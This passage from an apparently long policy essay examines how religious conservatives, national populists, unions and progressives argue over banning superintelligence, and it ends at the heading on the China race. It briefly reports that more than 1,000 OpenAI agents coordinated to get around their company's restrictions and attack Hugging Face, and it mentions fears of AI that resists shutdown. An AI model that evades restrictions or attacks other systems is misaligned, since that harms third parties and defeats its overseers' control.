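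Evangelical leaders came closer to opposing superintelligence in an open letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, sent it on May 21, 2025, five months before the Statement. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* describes it as a warning about out-of-control AI and the automation of human labor. The signatories wanted powerful tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked Trump for an advisory council, not a ban on such machines. The council would include people of faith and ethicists, and would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

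On the separate issue of preemption, the National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in opposing a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI. The association argued in *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence* that AI, like any technology, can serve good or evil purposes, and that state and federal governments both have a role in protecting citizens. The association was asking for regulation, and its president, Walter Kim, went further by signing the Statement.

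The Institute for Family Studies' position is harder to classify. It endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until certain conditions are met. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, though, Toscano drew on Catholic social teaching to discuss why society as a whole may need to govern technology and keep it accountable to families. This reasoning goes beyond asking parents to supervise their children's phones and could justify a good deal of regulation, but it would justify a ban on superintelligence only if no weaker rule could protect families.

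Religious support for a ban comes from individual leaders and from organizations that endorsed a much longer list of principles. The Statement's organizers can cite the support of prominent believers, but not of the Catholic Church or the Southern Baptist Convention.

### A superintelligence that was safe

Most of the religious objections to superintelligence would still apply even if researchers proved that a particular system would always accept correction and never harm anyone. The loss-of-control argument would no longer apply, but the system could still do every job better than people do, teach children more effectively and keep the sick company at any hour.

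Moore, Rodriguez and their co-signatories wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary. A safe superintelligence might bring about that world sooner than a dangerous one, because people would be more willing to use it. Leo doubts that "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values, is enough. He expects those who control AI to impose their own moral vision through it, and writes that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few".

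In principle, laws could address these objections without banning superintelligence. A government could keep a safe system out of classrooms and churches, reserve some jobs for people and put the system under public oversight. But the charge of pride condemns the attempt to create something superior to humanity, however well it turns out. Anyone who fully accepts that charge has a reason to want a permanent ban. Moore seems to lean this way, since in October 2025 he called such machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Believers who agree only with his May 2025 letter do not have to support a permanent ban, because the letter rules out machines that nobody can control.

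Scientists could meet one of the Statement's two lifting conditions by agreeing that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, but they have no special authority on whether it would be right to build it. Leo divides the subject in a similar way. When he presented the encyclical, he said that the Church had no technical answers but did bring "a wisdom concerning the human", according to the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). In an earlier message about AI and communication, he called the challenge "not technological, but anthropological", the US bishops' conference reported in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*.

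Only the "strong public buy-in" condition leaves room for the religious objection. Religious conservatives are part of the public and could refuse their support, which may be one reason they can sign a text whose other condition doesn't address their concern. But the condition could be met without them if enough other people approved, and someone who believes that building superintelligence is a sin will not think that a majority can make it right. Once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, many safety advocates would also have no reason left to oppose it, and religious conservatives would have to argue for a permanent ban largely by themselves.

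### Believers who would keep building

Other Christians start from the same doctrine and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that God made people in the image of a creator, so inventing things is part of their purpose. Leo accepts that technological innovation can be a human participation in the divine act of creation. He asks developers to take responsibility for their designs, not to stop work. The Vatican had Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, speak at the encyclical's presentation, where he said that AI companies needed informed critics. The organizers of the New Orleans meeting, by contrast, had kept the industry out.

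Evangelicals have said similar things for years. About 65 of their leaders initially endorsed a 2019 statement of principles that recognized AI would make "unprecedented possibilities" achievable and warned against using it without wisdom and care (Christianity Today, 2019). The Southern Baptist leaders wrote in 2026 that technology is a gift and that God has called people to cultivate it from the beginning. They added that God controls all things, including the development of AI, so nothing people create will surprise him. They meant this to encourage ministers, but a believer who accepts it may find it hard to share the safety advocates' alarm about extinction.

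Much of this case rests on the idea that AI is a tool. "Machines are tools, not persons," Leo said in October, when he rejected proposals to give AI systems legal personhood. He argued that such a status would obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". This view of AI's moral status fits the Declaration well, but treating it as a forecast of how AI will behave assumes that a superintelligence would stay under its owner's control. Safety advocates fear that it would not, and people might be unable to switch it off even if the church is right that it has no soul.

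Some conservatives want AI development to continue but want their values to shape it. Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that AI policy must protect the bonds of family and community and serve human flourishing. He takes flourishing to mean people's freedom to use their natural abilities to pursue goods such as truth, love, wisdom, community and justice. He also argues that the people who build AI have a duty to exercise moral judgment, and he wants that judgment to accompany progress.

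Competition with China divides believers more sharply. In their letter to Trump, the evangelical leaders wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. They wanted America to win the AI race and told him, "There is no alternative." Leo wants to take AI out of that race. NDTV Profit's *Pope Says AI Should Be Disarmed To Avoid Dominating Humanity* noted that this could bring him into conflict with Trump, who favors deregulation to stay ahead of China. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, said a few days before the encyclical came out that he would probably agree with some of it and might not agree with the rest.

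Moore signed both the letter and the Statement. The letter rules out victory "at any cost", so one can read it as asking America to win with useful tools and not build uncontrollable machines. On that reading, the two are compatible as long as China doesn't build such machines either. If China did, a believer who had signed both would have to choose between winning the race and keeping the prohibition.

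## The national populists' case

National populists object to superintelligence mainly because of who would own it. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon defined populism as "the manifestation of the sovereign will of the people". On this view, a few companies have no right to transform the country without its consent, even if their technology is safe. Religious conservatives are divided over whether America could slow down without losing to China. Populists think it could, because they believe China's progress depends on American technology.

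### Power and jobs

In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon said the main question in the fight over AI is "Who controls the country?" In Real America's Voice's *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025), he complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more regulation than all of AI. Stuart Russell often jokes that the same is true of a sandwich shop in San Francisco. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), Jeremy Kahn writes that the joke has become less true since California passed a law on the most advanced AI, but he thinks it still holds at the federal level.

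Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made a similar argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He said that the AI revolution was entrenching people who were already the most powerful in the world, according to *ICYMI* (2025), from his office. Founding Fuel's *Who will win the MAGA crown?* reports that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson fears AI would become an instrument of social control if corporate or bureaucratic elites dominated it, though he doesn't oppose it on technical grounds. Someone with that fear might distrust a federal AI agency as much as OpenAI.

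Populists also expect AI to take Americans' jobs. Hawley warned of millions out of work and cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Bannon told Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that AI was keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technology jobs. He thinks this is a major reason Trump has lost support among the young. The polling Mitchell cites shows that Trump's approval among them fell by 42 points in a year, but not why. Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent, was more cautious, saying that AI couldn't yet take Americans' jobs but that the losses would be drastic if it kept improving.

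This part of the case continues an older quarrel about trade and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wants to abolish the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire skilled workers from abroad. The Jordan Times' *Who will win the MAGA crown?* says her demand appeals to people who think that foreign technology workers depress wages and that AI will soon reduce the need for foreign programmers. But AI would presumably reduce the need for American programmers too.

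The comparison with trade understates what superintelligence could do. A worker who lost a factory job to imports could look for work that nobody can do from overseas, whereas superintelligence would leave far fewer jobs to move to. So the jobs argument is stronger against superintelligence than against current AI. But a ban on superintelligence wouldn't help a clerk whom a much weaker system could replace. To protect her, Congress would have to restrict how employers use ordinary AI.

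### Opposition to transhumanism

Populists often accuse the people building AI of transhumanism, which Pope Leo also criticizes. Allen wrote a book against it, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Hawley told the 2025 conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

His argument is partly religious, since he said that people are creatures, not gods. But he draws a political conclusion that Pope Leo doesn't. The American republic, he argued, rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. People's limits teach them humility, and because there is only one God, no person or class may rule over the rest. So people who used technology to escape those limits could also come to think themselves entitled to rule.

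Bannon's version is much cruder. In a speech transcribed by Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, he said the builders want to be immortal and are funding "human 2.0". He then borrowed the name of the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, and said the real target was homo sapiens. Listeners who already believed that theory could easily believe that elites were also plotting to replace humanity.

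Some technologists hope to defeat death or merge with machines. But a company with no such hopes could build an equally dangerous superintelligence just to make money, so the builders' philosophy is a poor guide to what their systems will do. Banning superintelligence would also not stop other transhumanist projects, such as brain implants that enhance healthy people.

### China and American technology

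AI companies and their allies often answer calls for restraint by saying that China would win the race. Amy Kremer of Humans First complained in *Episode 5289* of Bannon's War Room that whenever anyone talks about AI, "everybody says but we have to beat China".

Populists answer that American companies are helping China to compete. In Real America's Voice's *BANNON* (2025), Bannon accused Wall Street and Silicon Valley of arming the Chinese Communist Party with chips, money and AI. Hawley has introduced a bill that would ban American investment in Chinese AI and trade in AI technology with China. He also told Mitchell that to beat China, America should restrict its access to American semiconductors. This is an argument for winning the race, so someone could accept it and still want an American company to build superintelligence first.

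Bannon goes further, arguing that if China depends on American technology, cutting off the supply would give Washington time to regulate its own companies. His argument relies on his claim that "we give them everything". If Chinese developers could keep advancing with their own chips and engineers, America wouldn't gain that time.

NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that Bannon wants to expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies, which might even help China. It also cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. If the government expelled such people, many would probably take their skills back to China.

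### Who wants superintelligence stopped

Bannon signed both the Statement and the Declaration, so he has publicly called for a prohibition on superintelligence. His other demands are weaker. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter organized by Humans First. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they asked Trump to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before companies deploy them.

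Such a rule would let a company build a superintelligence and then ask permission to release it. Safety advocates fear that it could escape control before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a research environment, so a rule about release would not have stopped them.

In September NPR reported that Bannon wanted regulation but not a halt to American AI development. This is consistent with supporting a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban would not affect most AI. But a law based on his recent demands would set rules for testing and approval, and might not include a ban at all.

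Allen wants to obstruct the companies more generally. He told Mitchell that states should "throw sand in the gears" and give people harmed a way to seek redress. But he doubts that politics can solve the problem and expects the outcome to depend on what the public will accept.

Hawley mostly wants to protect children and withhold technology from China. In his speech, he called for strict technical standards to prevent harmful conversations between chatbots and minors, and said age checks deserved serious thought. A month later, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* said he was reportedly circulating a draft bill on AI companions. His office's account of the speech mentions no ban on superintelligence, and neither Greene's demand about visas nor Carlson's warning about elites implies one.

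Others on the right would rather punish companies than regulate them. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), reports that he promises to enforce existing laws strictly but warns against new rules that would shield the companies from competition. The threat of punishment can make companies more careful about ordinary harms, but punishment couldn't reverse a loss of control over superintelligence if safety advocates are right that the loss would be permanent.

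### The cartel charge

Bannon didn't welcome Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the other AI leaders as allies when they spoke in favor of slowing down in September 2026. He told the Pro-Human Assembly that "all they're trying to do is use a crisis" to their advantage "by creating a moat, a cartel", according to Scripps News. He added that the companies want to keep the profits while the public bears the risks, including possible bailouts (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

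A cartel is a group of companies that agree not to compete fully with each other. A moat is anything that protects a company from competitors, such as a rule that newcomers can't afford to follow. When an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, economists call the result regulatory capture.

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar, makes a very similar charge. The Washington Examiner quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". But Sacks thinks the companies exaggerate the danger, so he opposes a new federal agency for AI. Bannon accuses them of covering the danger up, and he wants an agency. A company can profit from a true warning, so the charge doesn't settle which of them is right about the danger.

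The charge of collusion is only partly convincing. The leading companies have often been on opposite sides. Gage reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a network that campaigns against strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants binding ones. But an agreement among rivals to slow down would restrict competition much as a cartel does, even if they made it for safety.

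Whether the charge about moats holds depends on the rule. If every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for an independent audit, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies this reasoning to the White House accord. The companies that signed already have most of the safety teams and board oversight they agreed to, but smaller competitors would have to build them from nothing if Congress turned the accord into law.

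According to Kahn, Amodei replied to such criticism in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. These limits address most of the objection, because a start-up would face the cost only once it had grown large or built a very powerful model. A company that can afford the computers for such a model can probably afford an audit.

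Government approval before release is more likely to protect large companies. They can hire lobbyists and wait through a long review, while a small company might run out of money. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't recall a model after releasing it, so a cautious official would have good reason to refuse approval. Rules that reserve the strongest models for approved customers have a similar effect on companies that use AI. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* warns that government insiders and favored corporations would get the best systems and everyone else would be locked out.

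Of the policies Bannon has supported, the approval rule in his May letter is the most likely to protect established AI companies from competition. He would presumably answer that the government, not the companies, would be in charge. But the model he has suggested, the Atomic Energy Commission, is an unfortunate choice for someone worried about regulatory capture. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 after critics complained that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

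A ban on superintelligence wouldn't protect rich companies from competition in the same way, because it would stop every company from building superintelligence instead of setting a standard that only rich ones can meet. The companies closest to building it would lose the most, and their competitors would have time to catch up.

The leading companies could still benefit from a ban. A newcomer could no longer overtake them by inventing something far more powerful, so their customers and data centers would protect them for longer. The conditions for lifting the ban could also help them. If officials decided company by company whether superintelligence was safe, the companies with the most money and safety researchers would probably qualify first, and the ban would turn into a licensing system. A permanent ban, which Sanders has proposed, would avoid this, so populists who fear a cartel have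 a reason to prefer it to the conditional ban that Bannon signed.

### The technology wing of the party

Bannon's opponents in the Republican Party are technology investors and founders who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Mitchell names Sacks, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after President Biden tried to regulate large technology companies.

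This wing also claims to oppose concentrated power. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", but that "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". On this view, many competing companies and freely available models would stop any one group from dominating, and a regulator would only help the biggest firms. Bannon thinks the technology investors are themselves the elite that needs restraining.

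Sacks's remedy could satisfy someone like Carlson, who mainly fears control by an elite, but it does much less for anyone who fears superintelligence itself. If a system could escape its owner's control, giving it to more owners would create more chances for it to escape.

Both sides have interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which would suffer most from rules with high fixed costs. At events the firm organized in San Francisco in October 2026, founders and investors said the government's hands-off approach would raise profits for companies that build AI for defense and security, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Bannon's audience already distrusts Silicon Valley.

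The national populists also disagree with technology companies about policies that have little to do with superintelligence. Greene opposes letting the companies hire skilled foreigners, and Hawley opposes letting Nvidia sell chips to China. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Bannon accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's base against him "while they line their pockets", according to Inquisitr's *Steve Bannon Says MAGA Will Turn on Trump Over Latest Executive Order* (2025).

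The quarrel is also personal, especially between Bannon and Musk. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) notes that Bannon has called Musk evil, a parasite and an illegal immigrant. The UnPopulist's *Will the Deep Fracture Between Tech Oligarchs and White Working Class Nativists Split MAGA?* attributes their hatred to the opposing interests they represent.

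But the two men have sounded much alike on the danger of AI. Bannon told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Musk had used about AI in 2014. Musk also signed the 2023 letter and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Bannon gave the industry's leaders no credit for their change of tone. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*, he said that oligarchs were finally having to admit "they've lied from the beginning" about the dangers.

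## The case made by unions and progressives

Unions and progressives are as angry at the owners of AI companies as the national populists are, but their argument starts with the workplace. They think AI moves income from workers to owners, that political power follows the income, and that superintelligence would complete the transfer.

### Income and bargaining power

When an employer replaces a clerk with AI software, the money that paid her wages becomes profit for the employer and the software's seller. If enough employers do this, workers get a smaller share of the national income. Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, complained in April 2026 that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

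Workers would lose power as well as pay, because a strike only works if the employer can't manage without the strikers for long. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, believes the AI industry's political project is to eliminate labor as a class, and with it the economic argument for labor rights. Bender and Hanna (2026) interviewed her in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast criticizing claims about AI.

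An employer with a superintelligence and capable robots would hardly need employees, so workers could win little by refusing to work. Most people would then depend on whatever the owners or the government chose to give them. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's Declaration describes a similar path as a "race to replace" people, first as creators and caregivers and then in most jobs and decisions.

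This argument assumes that AI will mostly replace workers rather than help them. Even with superintelligence, people might still have work if the computers needed to run it were scarce, because companies would save those computers for the most valuable tasks. But an employer would have little reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same task, so wages could be very low.

The argument also assumes that a few people will own the machines. If the public owned a large part of the AI companies, some of the profits could go to people who had lost their wages. Someone whose only objection to superintelligence is economic could therefore settle for public ownership instead of a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders wants both, for different reasons.

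### Sanders's change of emphasis

In 2025 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, treated AI mainly as a threat to jobs. That October, staff of the Senate labor committee published a report for him estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge which jobs AI could do, so the estimate is unreliable. He then called for a halt to data center construction so that the technology would benefit "all of us, not just the 1%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

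He was already worried about losing control of AI, though. Muldowney's *The Vermont Senator Keeps Platforming Boosterism* quotes a late 2025 Guardian article in which the senator mentioned "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, and cited his conversations with Geoffrey Hinton. This was then one of many worries, alongside the economy, warfare, emotional wellbeing and raising children.

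Jobs were still the main concern in early 2026. Sanders spoke at Stanford about the labor force and people's ability to deal with one another, according to *‘Slow this thing down’*. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). On April 16 he stood with union leaders and accused Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires of wanting to replace human workers.

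About two weeks later Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", with Max Tegmark among the speakers. He told the audience that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". By September, when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence, loss of control had become his main argument. His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, covers escaped AI agents, bioweapons and the companies' broken promises to pause, but doesn't mention jobs.

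Maréchal asked around in Washington why Sanders had changed, and people could tell her only that he had become convinced. His talks with Hinton probably contributed. He said at the panel that he isn't "a big tech guy" but saw a crisis of human survival that his Senate colleagues weren't discussing. When reporters raised the charge of alarmism in September, he answered that he would rather be an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

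He attacked "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" both when he proposed public ownership in June and when he proposed the ban in September. He had argued for decades that billionaires have too much power, and the loss-of-control argument gave him another reason to take decisions away from them.

### Half of every large AI company

On June 18, 2026, Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a government, such as Norway's, which invests the country's oil money. A one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, paid in shares, would finance Sanders's fund. According to Fortune (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Quartz (2026) adds that companies that reached that level later would also have to hand over shares.

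Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. It would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses so that they couldn't keep AI profits out of the fund's reach. Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that the public has a claim to what AI earns because AI companies built their systems from humanity's shared knowledge and the work of millions of other people.

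The $1,000 payment is less certain than the shares. A company that spends everything it earns on new data centers has no cash for a 5% dividend. The fund might then have to sell shares to make the payments, which would shrink the public's stake. If AI stocks fell by half, a 5% payment would fall to about $500.

Control of the companies may matter more to Sanders than the money. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders said the public must be able to slow AI down, and a commission with half the votes could in principle block a company from training a dangerous system.

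But it might not want to. A ban on superintelligence would probably lower the value of companies whose investors hope to build it, and every American would share that loss. Alaskans, who get a yearly payment from the state's oil fund, have a similar reason to care about oil revenue. A president who wanted faster development could also pick the people on Congress's list who were most willing to support it. The fund addresses the complaint about who profits from AI, but it could weaken public support for the ban Sanders proposed less than three months later.

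Opponents quoted by The Center Square thought the fund would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad, and one called it "nutty". But the idea of a public stake has some support in both parties. Vice President Vance said Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, though he prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

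### What the unions ask for

The American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and SAG-AFTRA endorsed the Declaration, including its prohibition on superintelligence. In their own programs, they mostly want a say in how employers and schools use AI.

The AFL-CIO's "Workers First Initiative on AI" seeks stronger rights to bargain over new technology. When the AFL-CIO announced it, Ed Wytkind, then interim head of the Tech Institute, called it "a positive vision for new AI-enabled technologies". In state legislatures, the federation wants to stop employers from using AI to spy on workers and to keep AI from making health care decisions without human oversight (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*), though a company could follow all these rules and still build a superintelligence.

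SAG-AFTRA wants actors to control digital copies of their faces and voices. After its 2023 strike, it won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent before making such a copy and to pay for using it. It also supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a similar right. Studios can copy actors with existing AI, so the union doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to want these protections.

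The teachers' union published guidelines for schools in 2024 that would leave decisions about classroom technology to educators and protect students' privacy. But it doesn't oppose all AI in education, and in July 2025 it announced an academy to train teachers in using AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Less than a year after the union took money from two of the companies that might build superintelligence, its president, Randi Weingarten, helped draft a text that would prohibit it. Taking the money and supporting a prohibition are compatible if the union wants useful AI without superintelligence, which is also what the Declaration asks for.

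None of the three appears to have run its own campaign for a ban on superintelligence, so their endorsement of the Declaration remains the best evidence that they support a ban. The AAUP, which represents university professors, has backed a different halt, the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez pause on data centers. It rejects what it calls a "false choice" between good union jobs and democratic control of technology. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions also stood beside Sanders in April when he called for that pause, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, though appearing with him doesn't commit their unions to it. Fain, for one, has also pressed for a 32-hour work week, which some AI enthusiasts think the technology could make possible.

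The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck, a narrower demand that would protect jobs more directly. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, told Axios that this is misguided because trucking is dangerous and unhealthy work. If self-driving trucks do become safer than human drivers, defending drivers' jobs will mean some avoidable deaths, and the union will need an argument other than public safety.

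### The building trades

Electricians, plumbers and other construction workers have the opposite interest, at least for now. In *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, Hsu (2026) interviewed Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice in northern Virginia who earns $43 an hour. He was working 60 hours a week on a data center, with overtime pay, and saving for a house. Data centers provide nearly half of his union local's work. According to the Associated Press' *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026), a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200, because data centers need power plants.

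Building trades unions have become some of the AI industry's most useful allies. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), which represents more than three million workers, announced partnerships with OpenAI, BlackRock and Meta in March 2026. A month later it signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). The electricians' union tells its members to lobby against data center moratoriums because they "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs", according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. By October the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the financial firm Blackstone in a new group to fight moratoriums.

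These unions do accept some regulation. NABTU (2026) praised a Senate bill that would set labor standards for building data centers. Jacobin suggests they could go further and use their position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. Such demands would be awkward for unions that have just signed partnerships with those companies, but the companies need their members' labor.

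The building trades disagree with the rest of labor about data centers. Most of the data centers Herrera's local has built serve cloud storage, banking and streaming, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect that work. A ban could still hurt the trades if companies build the largest AI facilities partly in the hope of reaching superintelligence. The local expects work from a $100 billion AI project in southern Virginia, and investors might spend less on such projects under a ban. NABTU is one of the AFL-CIO's largest members, which may be why the federation's Tech Institute endorsed the Declaration but the federation itself did not.

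### The charge that superintelligence is hype

Some of the AI industry's fiercest critics on the left refuse to join a campaign against superintelligence. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, study the harm AI does now. Gebru wrote in November 2025 that utopian and dystopian stories about a superintelligence that doesn't exist are marketing, according to *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing* (2025), on the cryptocurrency news site Blockchain.News. On this view, a senator who warns that OpenAI might end the world is also telling investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful.

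They also think the warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC companies use the warnings to say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit labor. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes the same pattern in government. It points out that Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on extreme, hypothetical risks, and that even the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms, has a section on risks that might come later.

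Maréchal objects that talk of a machine seizing power hides the responsibility of the people who build it, sell it and profit from it. "The problem here is people," she said. She pointed out that when people compare AI to nuclear weapons, they forget that nobody thinks of a bomb as making its own decisions.

The argument that warnings about superintelligence are marketing is stronger against executives than against the coalition. An executive who warns about superintelligence while building it may well be advertising. But Sanders wants to make the product illegal, so he is unlikely to be trying to promote it. Fear could still raise share prices as long as investors don't expect a ban to pass.

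Bender's stronger claim is that superintelligence is "never gonna happen", and that so-called AI agents are text-producing machines that people have connected to other software, which results in random actions. She said this in May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,000 agents had sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, so "random" is a poor description of what they did. The attack doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, and Maréchal's point about responsibility still holds up well. People at OpenAI built those agents and gave them their task, and Sanders's office notes that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

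### Whether both concerns need the same controls

Others on the left reply that people worried about surveillance at work and people worried about extinction both need public power over AI companies. A legal duty to test systems before release could catch a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as a system that resists being switched off. Liability would make companies pay for either kind of failure. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that superintelligence is coming, but he blames several present harms on reckless experiments by companies pursuing it. If he is right, stopping that pursuit would help even if superintelligence is impossible.

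There is some evidence that the two camps can work together. The AFL-CIO, the teachers' union and the Future of Life Institute all signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, asking Congress to protect workers from harmful uses of AI. So did Data & Society, which studies how technology affects people now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, endorsed the Declaration, although she has long criticized "doomer" stories for focusing on hypothetical harm to the powerful over present harm to marginalized people (Belshaw, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*).

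The overlap has limits, because a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop employers from spying on their workers. Congress also passes few laws on technology, so supporters of the two causes may have to compete for its time. Sanders introduced the public-ownership bill after his panel on extinction, so worrying about extinction didn't make him drop his economic concerns, but his September announcement left workers out.

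Maréchal would object to the alliance even if the two sides agreed on every rule. She thinks progressives mistake effective altruists for friends only because both oppose right-wing technology investors, and that donations make this mistake easier. Gage counts $44.4 million in midterm spending by political committees of safety advocates and progressive populists, and none by scholars of AI's present harms. Maréchal sees the technology industry's takeover of the federal government under Trump as the most urgent danger, so an alliance that includes Steve Bannon, who helped bring Trump to power, is hard for her to accept.

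## The case against the coalition's demand

Emily Bender and some other critics on the left reject the campaign because they don't believe anyone will build superintelligence. Most other opponents of the campaign take the prospect seriously. Some want companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. Others share much of the safety advocates' worry and want rules or a slower pace, but not a ban.

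### Lives and growth

Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major backers of Leading the Future, a network that spent heavily on the midterms. Gage says the network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who doesn't belong to this camp, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a ban that delayed such cures would lead to the deaths of many people who are ill today.

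Whether a ban would save more lives than it lost depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year and a ban delayed it by five years, so that 50 million people died who would otherwise have lived. If the delay cut the chance of superintelligence killing all eight billion people on Earth from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average, more than the 50 million lost. But someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would expect even removing the danger completely to save only 8 million lives, and would therefore consider the ban a terrible mistake.

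The ban would delay fewer cures if weaker AI could find most of them, because the Statement forbids only superintelligence. Nobody knows how many cures would require a system that outperforms all humans. As for growth, according to the blog Continuations, businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI companies gain less and less by racing ahead. That is plausible for office work but less convincing for scientific research, where a stronger model might solve a problem that no number of weaker ones could.

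### The race with China

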